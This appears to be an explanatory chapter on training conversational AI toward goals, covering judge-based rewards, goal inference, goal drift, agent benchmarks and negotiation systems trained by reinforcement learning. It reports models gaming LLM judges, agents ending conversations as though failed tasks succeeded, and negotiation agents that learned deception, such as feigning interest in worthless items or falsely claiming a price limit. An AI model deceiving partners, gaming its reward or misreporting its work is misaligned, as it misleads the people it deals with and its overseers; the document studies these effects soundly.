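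The plain model could evidently produce successful conversations, but nothing made it favor them over unsuccessful ones. The scorer selects the successful ones and also does part of the task itself. It extracts the customer's requirements from each rollout and checks them against the table with an ordinary program, so the language model only has to produce the right flight once in 32 attempts.

### Training for a judge's approval

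Everyday conversation has no task outcome to check, such as a completed booking, so researchers often have a second language model grade the replies. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tested the effect of training a model to earn high grades. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and DailyDialog, a corpus of about 13,000 written conversations about daily life. The model had to produce the next thing a person said.

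They compared two rewards, each with and without a stretch of written reasoning before the reply. For the first reward, the model wrote 16 candidate replies at each point, and a judge (the same kind of model) gave each one up to one point for matching the meaning of the real reply and up to one for including all its information. The second reward was the log-probability of the real reply. Without reasoning, this is ordinary imitation training. With reasoning, the model first writes some thoughts $z$ about the conversation $x$, and training maximises

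$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] \;\le\; \log p(y \mid x),$$

where $y$ is the real reply. Thoughts earn reward only if they make the real reply more likely, and the inequality guarantees that pushing up the left side pushes up a lower bound on the quantity of interest.

Two people then compared the models' replies with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which. A win rate of 50% would mean they had no preference.

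| Training | Judge's score at the end (out of 2) | Mean log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training while the model got worse at predicting people, and reasoning made both effects stronger. Models trained on these scores wrote long, effusive replies, repeated what the other speaker had just said, asked needless questions and sometimes offered several alternative replies in parentheses. Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of these habits with filters and a reward for suitable length, but new ones appeared. A much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was harder to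 exploit, but the researchers considered it too expensive to train with.

The experiment shows that when a model trains on one measure of likeness to people and can satisfy it in unintended ways, that measure can rise while another collapses. It does not show that pursuing a goal ruins a system's language, because DailyDialog has no task outcomes and both rewards were meant to measure likeness to people. CALM was trained to make bookings that a program could verify, and its perplexity barely changed.

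Judges can still be a useful source of reward. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a far larger judge and instead asked it which of two replies the real person had written, given samples of that person's earlier messages. They capped the reward so that a reply earned nothing extra for seeming more human than the real one. On chats with AI assistants, people picked the resulting model's reply over the real one 57% of the time, against 49% after imitation alone. On Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%. A version trained to match the content of the real reply did about as well on Reddit but scored 50% on the chats. In tests with a separate judge, Wang and colleagues' method also beat their adaptation of Gandhi and colleagues' log-probability reward.

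Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) got worse results with judges in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They trained models to play the user of an AI assistant, who has a task to convey and should write like a real person. When a judge supplied the reward for naturalness, at most 25% of the conversations passed for human with any of three detectors, compared with 42% when there was no naturalness reward. This may differ from Wang and colleagues' result because trained detectors that see a whole conversation can pick up regularities that a judge or a person reading one reply would miss.

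Gul and colleagues also found the split between likeness and task on the user's side of the conversation:

- UserLM-8B, which imitates real users, passed for human in 50% of conversations but conveyed only 64% of its task.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, instructed to act as a user, conveyed 80% and passed in 10%.
- Their own model, UserLM-2.0, conveyed 88% and passed in 72%. It started from imitation and then trained on rewards for both, with a detector that they retrained every 25 steps to keep up with its tricks.

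Its success makes it hard to maintain that a system must give up one quality to get the other.

### What each measure can detect

Because perplexity and log-probability are computed on fixed test text, a system can't improve its score with flattery or length. They are good measures for someone who wants to simulate people, as Gandhi and colleagues do. But for a booking system, they miss errors in the few tokens that matter most, and they penalise any useful behaviour that was rare in the corpus, such as a clarifying question that the agency's clerks never needed to ask.

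Human raters and model judges can recognise a good reply even when its wording differs from the reference reply, which BLEU can't. But Gandhi and colleagues' raters saw only a conversation and two possible next lines, which isn't enough to judge an outcome. To choose between offering flight 1011 and offering flight 1012, a rater would also need the customer's requirements and the flight table.

Task success counts a booking on the wrong flight as a failure, but it ignores manner, so a rude system that books correctly gets full marks. The score also depends on the answer key. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline version of τ-bench, a widely used test with simulated customers, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answers in the key. The simulated customers can also distort the score. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls them unreliable stand-ins for people.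 A simulated customer that omits a requirement, as imitation-trained simulators tend to, can make a competent system appear to fail.

Models far larger than GPT-2 still fail at some airline tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) collected runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on the successor test τ²-bench. The models succeeded in 1,404 of 1,797 airline conversations, or 78%. This can't be compared with CALM's 88% because the tasks are different. Of the airline failures, 45% were "false successes", in which the system ended the conversation as though it had completed the task. That happened in about one airline conversation in ten, and the customer wouldn't know the task had failed until she checked her booking.

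## Do large language models pick up goals from text anyway?

People write for reasons. A seller describes a bicycle to get someone to buy it, and a disappointed customer writes a review to warn other buyers. A model that predicts such text well may have to learn something about those reasons, and large language models train on far more of this text than any booking system does. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) develops this idea into the strongest objection to the argument that learning to predict conversations does not make a system pursue its users' goals.

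He claims that a language model, while predicting the next word, sometimes forms a rough, partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far. He also claims that this representation then affects what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions affect what she says.

### Inferring the author

Andreas breaks the production of text into three steps. A person has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and turns the intention into an utterance $U$:

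$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I).$$

Each line of the recipe is a random draw that depends on the one before. The training data contain only the utterances, but a model will predict the rest of a document better if it can infer from the beginning what sort of person is writing.

To demonstrate this, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes, and nothing in it identifies the author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict what comes next in 10,000 of these articles. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second and 36% only the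 third. A simple classifier could tell which kind of author had written an article 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

That is about as good as anyone could do, if each statement is one token and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes everything will pick the first five statements from a single set one time in 16, and then can't be told apart from an author who believes only that set. Authors who believe everything write a third of the articles, so even a perfect reader would misjudge one article in 48.

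Andreas also tested the second claim by setting the network's starting state to its average state on articles by the first kind of author, and 89% of what it then wrote fitted that kind of author.

All of this is consistent with the earlier argument that a predictor averages over hidden goals. Andreas's argument is about how well a model can infer the goal, which is the factor $p(g \mid h)$ in that average. The travel agency's callers gave the model nothing to infer the goal from.

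A network starts a new article with no particular author specified, and the first statement it generates narrows down who is supposed to be writing. The same inference in a booking system would be the self-delusion described earlier, but it does no harm here because the article has no real author that the network could be wrong about.

### Reviews, beakers and Professor Smith

Andreas's evidence from real text begins with an experiment by Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. On film reviews, this unit's value alone predicted with 92% accuracy whether the rating was good or bad. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints, respectively.

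Another experiment, by Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), used text adventures and simple laboratory instructions. The models' internal states encoded facts such as whether a beaker was full, with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied them. After the researchers edited an internal state to represent a full beaker as empty, the models never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

For desires, Andreas uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to tell the truth, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. The prompts contained only unrelated questions, so the model could not have copied the answers from them.

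These experiments don't support the objection equally well. Sentiment affects the wording of much of a review, so it is far easier to infer than a customer's maximum price for a flight. The beaker experiment concerns beliefs about the world, not desires. Only the Professor Smith result concerns a goal, and it is based on the model's answers rather than a representation found inside the model. The prompt could have produced more correct answers just by making the model write more like a textbook.

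Andreas himself calls the representations "narrow slices useful for specific tasks". He gives several reasons why models fail to infer goals or act on them:

- Training data rarely state what an author wanted, and learning a hidden variable without any labels is hard. Even a few documents with notes on their authors' aims might help.
- The models of 2022 could take in only a few thousand tokens at a time, too few to describe everything a person believes and wants.
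- A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, while planning often requires an open-ended search.

The last two limits have since loosened. Models now take in far longer texts, and many write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them do more computation. Andreas discussed early versions of this technique. He concluded that training on text provides a starting point for systems that pursue goals, and that such systems would need further components and training.

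### Knowing a goal and keeping to it

Suppose a customer asks a booking assistant to find the cheapest flight to Seattle. The assistant's internal state may encode "cheapest" without that information affecting which flight it offers. Or the assistant may offer the cheapest flight at first but recommend a more expensive one after twenty messages about seats and luggage. Evidence that a model represents a goal therefore doesn't show whether the model will act on it, or for how long.

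In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, move step by step through a grid of open squares and walls towards a goal square. The model could see the whole grid. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on its internal activity and recovered a coarse map that included the model's position and the goal, as well as several planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map.

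When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, which the model picked up 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of those runs, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key. Keys in stories and puzzles usually have a purpose, so the model may have learned from text to pick them up.

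The model also chose worse moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system that misses a goal may simply lack the ability to reach it. That was true of the small booking model, which failed mainly because it couldn't look things up in a flight table.

Testing whether a system keeps to a goal over a long task is harder, because the test has to include something that could draw the system away from it. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave language models an instruction and then exposed them to competing goals, over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All the models tended to stray further from the instruction when the task was long, demanded adaptation and put pressure on them. This seems to be partly because they became more likely to continue patterns in the context.

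More recent models do better, but they can still drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), models managing a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation were told to maximise profit, and they largely kept to this goal under pressure. But when their context began with the record of a weaker model that had already strayed from the goal, they often strayed too. How well a model generally prioritised its instructions did not reliably predict whether it would resist. Andreas's account would lead one to expect models to continue the drift, because if a model infers from the context who is acting, a record of someone neglecting the goal is evidence that the actor neglects it.

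### What assistants learn after prediction

A model trained only to predict text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training, before they release it as an assistant. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) divides post-training into fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences and reinforcement learning.

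The usual first step, instruction tuning, is still imitation. The model trains on requests paired with good replies, using the same loss as before, but every reply in the new corpus was written to help the user.

Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Oracle Has Spoken*, measured what this step does to Pythia, a family of models trained only on prediction. They fine-tuned five sizes of Pythia on samples of 10,000 conversations from each of three collections and had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate the replies. The largest model's score for recognising what the user intended rose from 1.75 to 7.56, while the smallest model's rose only from 1.00 to 1.65. The models did not improve on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that the training mostly changed how they used what they had already learned. However, GPT-4's scores for recognising intentions rose and fell almost in step with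 its scores for turn-taking, coherence and keeping track of references, so all four may reflect a general impression of quality rather than separate skills.

In preference training, people, or a model standing in for them, compare candidate replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This rewards replies that look helpful, which is closer to the user's interests than matching a recorded conversation. But someone comparing two replies usually can't see whether the user achieves their goal, such as booking the right flight.

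Reinforcement learning on task outcomes fills that gap because a program checks the result, for example by running tests on software. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) contrasts imitation, which fits the model to fixed examples, with reinforcement learning, in which the model explores by generating new attempts as its policy changes. Reinforcement learning is also the first of these steps that can train the model directly on the reward that imitation left out.

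Even after all three, assistants often fail to ask what an unclear request means, so learning to complete a stated task doesn't guarantee that a system will find out which task its user has in mind.

### Where do software agents get their success?

Current AI agents complete long software tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability with the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models and found that their capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its explanatory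 page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are those of someone new to the project.

Large language models began as text predictors and now pursue assigned goals through long tasks, so it matters which part of their training made that possible. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested base models, which have been trained to predict text but haven't gone through the later stages of training. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model has to fix by reading, editing and testing code.

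A base model isn't trained to follow instructions, so the researchers presented each task as a document to continue, written like a log of a programmer's thoughts, commands and their results. Another model had already written the first three steps. If the base model tried to finish without editing anything, or got stuck repeating a command, it received one general hint.

| Behaviour on SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
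|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved on one attempt | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
| Explicitly handed in a solution | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |
| Ended with no change to the code | 23% | 13% | 35% | 2% |

The post-trained versions ran without the log format or the opening steps, so the differences between the columns don't measure the effect of post-training exactly. But base models clearly solve a good share of the problems, as Andreas's argument would suggest. The opening steps show a competent programmer working on a bug, and the model continues in the same way.

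The base models lacked persistence most. They often didn't recover after a failed test or didn't hand in their work. They were also erratic. The MiMo base model solved 59% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, but only 16% in all eight. Like the small booking model, which did far better once a scorer picked the best of its 32 simulated continuations, it could succeed through prediction alone, but not reliably.

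The kind of text matters too. Qin and colleagues trained a model on prediction in five stages. After the second stage, 97% of its tool commands were valid, but it solved only 10% of the problems. The third stage added records of agents working through tasks and quadrupled the length of text the model trained on, and its success rate rose to 27%. Because both changes came at once, the gain can't be credited to the records alone. Still, such records show somebody pursuing a goal step by step and the result of each step. Film subtitles and forum threads contain little of that, so a base model's success at software tasks is weak evidence of what it would learn from human conversations.

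How well a model can learn to act as an agent in post-training also depends strongly on the course of its prediction training, according to *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes a model with 2.5 billion parameters. The paper recommends preserving a wide range of behaviour during prediction training, which makes sense because trial and error can strengthen only what a model sometimes tries.

The pattern of recent successes suggests that outcome rewards matter too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review* that links the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs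 useful. This evidence is only suggestive, because tasks that are easy to check may also be easier in other ways. Most conversations are hard for a program to check.

### The same model in a chat and in a tool loop

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, asked whether the persistence that models show with tools would carry over to conversation. A tool call is a structured request a model makes to run a program, such as a search, and get the result back. The model's private reasoning stays in its context between tool calls, but in an ordinary chat, its reasoning about earlier replies is often missing.

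The researchers turned conversation into tool use. To speak, the model called a tool named "interact" with its utterance, and the partner's answer came back as the tool's result. They compared this with ordinary chat, with and without reasoning before each reply. The goals, partners and permitted actions stayed the same, and the models received no further training. Two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, went through 15,678 conversations in four settings:

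- **SOTOPIA** gives two characters profiles and private social goals, such as persuading a friend to come on a trip. The experiment used 14 of its hard scenarios, and a judging model scored how far each character achieved its goal.
- **ESC-Eval** has the model give emotional support to somebody in distress, based on 331 descriptions of people and their problems.
- **Persuasion for Good** has the model persuade a partner who has earned $2 to donate part of it to the charity Save the Children.
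- **CraigslistBargain** has the model bargain as a buyer over goods from the classified-ads site.

In each setting, the prompt told the model its role and what to aim for. In bargaining, for example, it stated the buyer's target price. The score, called the margin, compares the agreed price $p$ with the buyer's target $t_b$ and with the midpoint $m$ between the buyer's and seller's targets:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{m - p}{m - t_b}.$$

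If the buyer hopes to pay $80 and the seller hopes to get $100, a price of $80 scores 1 and a price of $90 scores 0. If they don't agree on a price, the score is also 0.

The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash. It includes an extra test in which the model chatted normally but kept its earlier reasoning.

| Outcome | Chat, no reasoning | Chat, reasoning | Chat, reasoning kept | Tool calls |
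|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA goal score (out of 10) | 7.92 | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Emotional support rating (out of 4) | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Mean donation (out of $2) | $0.63 | $0.68 | $0.67 | $0.76 |
| Buyer's margin | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

In the $80 and $100 example, the margins of 0.40, 0.51 and 0.73 correspond to prices of $86.00, $84.90 and $82.70. DeepSeek-v4-Flash also did best with tool calls in all four settings. Its margin rose from 0.16 without reasoning to 0.38 with reasoning and 0.51 with tool calls, but its mean donation was almost the same with reasoning ($0.67) as with tool calls ($0.69).

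With the same weights and the same stated goal, the model therefore pursued that goal more or less well depending on how it received the conversation. Its margin rose from 0.40 to 0.73 without it learning anything new about bargaining, so it must already have been able to bargain better. Keeping the reasoning in chat raised the margin by 0.06 and lowered the other three scores, so it explains only a small part of the difference.

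A plausible explanation is that post-training taught these models to work towards results in tool loops, and that a conversation in the same form brings out the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar but didn't test it inside the models. Format also had a large effect on Qin and colleagues' base models. The Qwen base model solved 33% of a sample of 100 software problems when the log mixed ordinary text with tags, and 4% when the log used only a rigid data format.

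The models' behaviour suggests where the gains came from. With tool calls, buyers made lower opening offers and ended at lower prices, even though they conceded more in between. In the SOTOPIA scenario about a weekend trip, the friend always declined the original invitation. The models then asked about the friend's existing plans in 14 of 30 conversations with tool calls, compared with 5 of 30 in chat with reasoning. They secured concrete arrangements for a later trip in 22 conversations with tool calls, compared with 12 in chat with reasoning. The models seem to have kept pursuing the goal more often with tool calls after the first attempt failed, although Chen and colleagues picked this scenario because the gains there were large.

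Tool calls may have increased donations for a narrower reason. The models opened by mentioning a donation of less than a dollar more often in chat than with tool calls. Because the conversation ended as soon as the partner decided on an amount, that small suggestion could become the final donation. Where neither format led to such an opening, tool calls did not increase donations.

All the partners were simulated. GPT-4o played the other SOTOPIA character and also scored the conversations, while GPT-6-Luna played the donors and sellers. No money changed hands, and a person might resent a low opening offer that a simulated seller treats as part of the game. Every format faced the same partners, so the comparison between formats is more reliable than any single score, but people could respond differently to the tactics that tool calls encouraged. A larger donation or a lower price serves only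 the goal assigned to the model, and the other party may have wanted the opposite.

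## How can a system learn to reach a goal by practising on a simulated partner?

To practise conversation by reinforcement learning, a system needs a partner that responds to what it says. Recordings can't respond and practising with people is slow, so researchers often use a second model, the simulated partner, as the other speaker.

### Rewarding a conversation for carrying on

Li and colleagues set two copies of a small-talk model talking to each other. Models trained to imitate film subtitles often answered "I don't know", a common reply that fits almost any context, and two of them together soon got stuck repeating themselves. The researchers scored each utterance $a$ by

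$$r(a) = 0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3.$$

The first term, $r_1$, is high if the original model is unlikely to answer $a$ with one of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". The second is high if $a$ differs from the same speaker's previous utterance. The third is high if $a$ is a likely reply to what came before and the preceding utterance can be guessed from $a$.

The model trained on this reward held simulated conversations averaging 4.48 turns, compared with 2.68 for plain imitation. This comparison favours the method because the researchers counted a conversation as over once a speaker gave a dull reply or repeated itself, both of which the reward penalises. Human judges, who provide better evidence, preferred the trained model's five-turn conversations to a stronger baseline's in 72% of comparisons and the baseline's in 12%. The two were nearly even on single replies.

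Some conversations still got stuck in loops. In one, the speakers kept asking each other's name and age, and the reward did not penalize the repetition because it compared only consecutive turns. Li and colleagues concede that no hand-written reward can cover everything that makes a conversation good.

A more basic limitation is that neither speaker in these conversations has a goal of its own. The reward assigns them one, but it concerns the conversation itself. A traveller who asks when the train leaves is best served by one short answer, but the trained model tended to end its replies with another question. Training a system to help a speaker reach a goal requires a task in which speakers have goals and a program can check whether they reached them.

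### Books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built such a task. Two people see the same five to seven books, hats and balls, and have to divide them by exchanging messages. Each has private values for the items that add up to 10 points, set so that they can't both get everything they want. At the end, each separately enters the agreed split. Both score zero if the entries conflict or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns. Paid online workers held 5,808 of these negotiations. They agreed on a split in 80% and scored 6.0 points on average.

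The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate the workers. Its input included the number of each item and what each was worth to the speaker, the equivalent of the card that the travel agency's system was never given. The network learned to predict both speakers' words, and an extra component used the finished conversation to enter how the items were split.

This model wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. Against people it scored 4.7 points on average, and they scored 5.8. Lewis and colleagues point out that there are few ways to accept an offer and many ways to make another one, so accepting is often the likeliest single reply. Suppose that at some point people accept 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six counter-offers, at 10% each. The researchers used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them. If each reply were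 a single choice, the model would then accept in

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 6 \times 0.1^2} \approx 73\%$$

of cases. The model's knowledge of its own values didn't prevent this, because imitation training ignores the score.

### Practice against a frozen copy

To train the model on points, Lewis and colleagues made two copies of it. One copy, the learner, changed during training, while the other stayed frozen. Each practice negotiation had four steps:

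1. A program gives the copies a set of items and gives each copy its own values.
2. The copies negotiate, drawing their words at random in proportion to their (sharpened) probabilities.
3. Both enter a split, and the program works out the learner's score $r$.
4. The learner's words become more likely if $r$ is above the running average $\mu$ of earlier scores, and less likely if it is below.

The last step uses a rule called REINFORCE. Write $g$ for the learner's items and values, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, $T$ for the length of the conversation and $A$ for the positions at which the learner was speaking. The rule changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

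$$\sum_{t \in A} \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, g).$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the change in the parameters that would make the token more likely. Imitation training applies the same change with a weight of 1 to every recorded token, whereas here the weight depends on the score. The researchers set $\gamma = 0.95$, so a score of 9 against an average of 6 gives the last token a weight of 3 and a token twenty places earlier a weight of about 1.1. A score of 2 would make the weights negative.

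The rule doesn't separate the words that led to the points from the other words, so a foolish remark in a successful negotiation also becomes more likely. These errors cancel out only over many negotiations, and Lewis and colleagues simulated 4,086 of them.

### Looking ahead with rollouts

The second method is to choose each reply with rollouts, as Snell and colleagues later did in flight booking. At each turn, the system samples 10 candidate replies and, playing both speakers, continues the negotiation to its end five times from each. It then gives candidate $u$ the value

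$$\hat R(u) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} r(o_s)\,p_\theta(o_s \mid x_s, g),$$

where $x_s$ is the $s$-th simulated conversation and $o_s$ the split the model reads from it. The probability lowers the value of endings that leave the split unclear, since conflicting entries score zero. The system says the candidate with the highest value.

Suppose the partner has offered a split worth 5 points. Accepting it scores 5 in every simulation. In five simulations, a counter-offer scores 8 three times, 6 once and 0 once, when the talks collapse. Its average is 6, so the system makes the counter-offer. But if real partners walk away in two cases out of five instead of one, leaving scores of 8, 8, 8, 0 and 0, the average is only 4.8 and the system should have accepted. The method therefore depends on how accurately the model predicts people's responses.

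### What happened with people

Lewis and colleagues tested four systems on new sets of items, first against the frozen imitation model and then against online workers. They told the workers that their partners were human. In the table, each pair of scores lists the system's score first, and failed negotiations count as zero in every column except the last.

| System | Score against imitation model | Agreed | Score against people | Agreed | Score in completed deals with people |
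|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 v. 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 v. 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 v. 7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 v. 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 v. 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 v. 7.5 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 v. 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 v. 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 v. 7.4 |
| Both | 8.3 v. 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 v. 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 v. 7.1 |

Reinforcement learning and rollouts each raised scores considerably against the simulated partner, and combining them raised scores most. Against people, reinforcement learning alone scored lower than imitation. The combined system was the only one that outscored its human partners, but mainly because the partners did worse. It averaged 4.6, no better than imitation's 4.7, and more than two in five of its negotiations failed.

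Lewis and colleagues conclude that their trained agents outperform imitation-based ones in negotiations with people. Reinforcement learning improved the points per completed deal and the margin over the partner, but not the average score, which the training was meant to raise. Only rollouts without reinforcement learning improved the average score, from 4.7 to 5.2. The averages come without margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

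The workers' scores also matter if the system is meant to be useful to the people it talks to. Workers averaged 6.0 points with each other but only 4.2 with the most heavily optimised system. The two sides' combined score fell from about 12 to 8.8, although the deals they did complete were more efficient than those with the imitation model.

### Partners who don't walk away

The agreement rates suggest that the systems learned to keep rephrasing the same demand because they trained or planned against a partner that tended to give in. People often preferred no deal, worth nothing, to giving in to somebody who wouldn't compromise. The simulated partner rarely did this, so neither practice nor rollouts showed the system how often stubbornness would end in no deal.

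Some messages also began with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed the workers. In the recorded negotiations, messages that began this way usually ended the bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the system therefore predicted that such an opening would get its offer accepted. This works on a simulated partner trained on those negotiations, but not on people who read the whole message.

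A partner that can refuse helps. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters on real product listings, against a frozen seller with a secret cost. With budget $B$, seller's cost $C$ and final price $P$, the buyer's reward for a deal was

$$R = \frac{B-P}{|B-C|},$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1, and no deal earned 0. The program blocked any reply in which the seller went below its cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from the seller's mistakes. An offer above the buyer's own budget ended the negotiation with a penalty of −1.

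The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which the seller kept refusing, so deals became rarer for a while. The buyer then raised its opening offers, and deals recovered. Later it lowered them again, but it now bargained for longer and still reached a deal about 90% of the time. Lewis and colleagues' learner had no similar period of failure that would have led it to moderate its demands.

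Even so, the buyer did worse against an unfamiliar seller. It reached a deal in 92% of tests against the kind of seller it had trained on, but in only 75% against GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. When GPT-5.4 played the buyer, it reached a deal in 91% of tests. Liu and colleagues report average rewards of 0.41 for their buyer and 0.18 for GPT-5.4. The 0.41 looks too high, because it equals the average share of the gains in completed deals, and a quarter of the negotiations earned nothing. About 0.31 would fit better, which is still well above GPT-5.4's 0.18.

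In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) looked for this problem by training sellers against two GPT models and testing them against two buyers not used in training, a newer GPT model and Claude Sonnet 5. When they trained their smallest seller with large updates, its average score rose, but mostly against the GPT buyer. Its scores against the two buyers differed by 0.175 on a scale from −0.3 to 1, compared with at most 0.08 for other versions of the same seller. The test included only one buyer from each model family, so the gap could be due to a peculiarity of either model.

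The larger sellers, trained more gently, improved with both new buyers. But at the gentlest setting, the buyers lost about 90% as much as the two largest sellers gained, so those sellers had mostly learned to shift value from the buyers to themselves.

### Interest in worthless items

A negotiation in Lewis and colleagues' paper shows how a system can gain by asking for items it doesn't value. The system, which used both reinforcement learning and rollouts, negotiated with a human over four books, two hats and a ball. Only the hats were worth anything to the system, at 5 points each. The human valued every item, and each hat was worth 2 points to her.

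The system opened by offering her the ball and asking for everything else. She refused because the ball alone was worth almost nothing to her. The system then said it needed the hats and offered her the rest, which she accepted. It scored 10 and she scored 6.

Giving up the books looked like a concession, although they were worthless to the system. If the partner had known this, she could have held out for one of the hats, which would have raised her score to 8 and left the system with 5. Nobody programmed this tactic or rewarded the system specifically for using it. Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" of it and concluded that their agents had learned to deceive simply by trying to achieve their goals.

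The system could use this tactic without representing what its partner believes. People also open by asking for too much, so the imitation model would sometimes suggest such an opening, and rollouts would select it whenever the simulated negotiations ended well. The effect on the partner is the same whatever happens inside the system. The paper doesn't report how often the tactic occurred or whether the imitation model used it less.

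Later systems produced plainer falsehoods. In one test, Liu and colleagues' trained buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product. It offered $10, then $25, then $30, said it could go no higher, and got the product for $30. The untrained model opened at $50 and paid the full $56. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model to maximise its own gains made it bargain harder and less honestly, whether it knew more or less than its partner. This happened even though the training did not reward deception and penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour.

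Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) report a seemingly contrary result in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the game with books, hats and balls, and had GPT-4 check its messages for lies about an item's worth, impossible proposals and statements that contradicted what the players had agreed. The share of faulty messages fell from 27% to 6% with training. But this measure combines lies with blunders, and the untrained model blundered often. The measure also misses cases where a model asks for books that are worthless to it, because such a request states nothing false. So a model can make fewer false statements and still learn to mislead.

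### Language drift

When Lewis and colleagues let both copies of the model learn, the copies' messages diverged from human language. This loss of normal grammar or word meaning under training on reward is called language drift. It happens because a reward for success does not favour English if the two models can succeed without it. To prevent drift, Lewis and colleagues kept the partner's parameters fixed and added one round of imitation training after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

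Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, found a way to measure language drift. One network translated a French caption into English, and another translated that English into German. Both learned from how well the second predicted the correct German, and nothing rewarded good English. The researchers could use BLEU to compare both the English and the German with human translations.

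| Training | BLEU of the English | BLEU of the German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, from reward alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With a reward for likely English | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| With a further reward for matching the picture | 26.2 | 27.9 |

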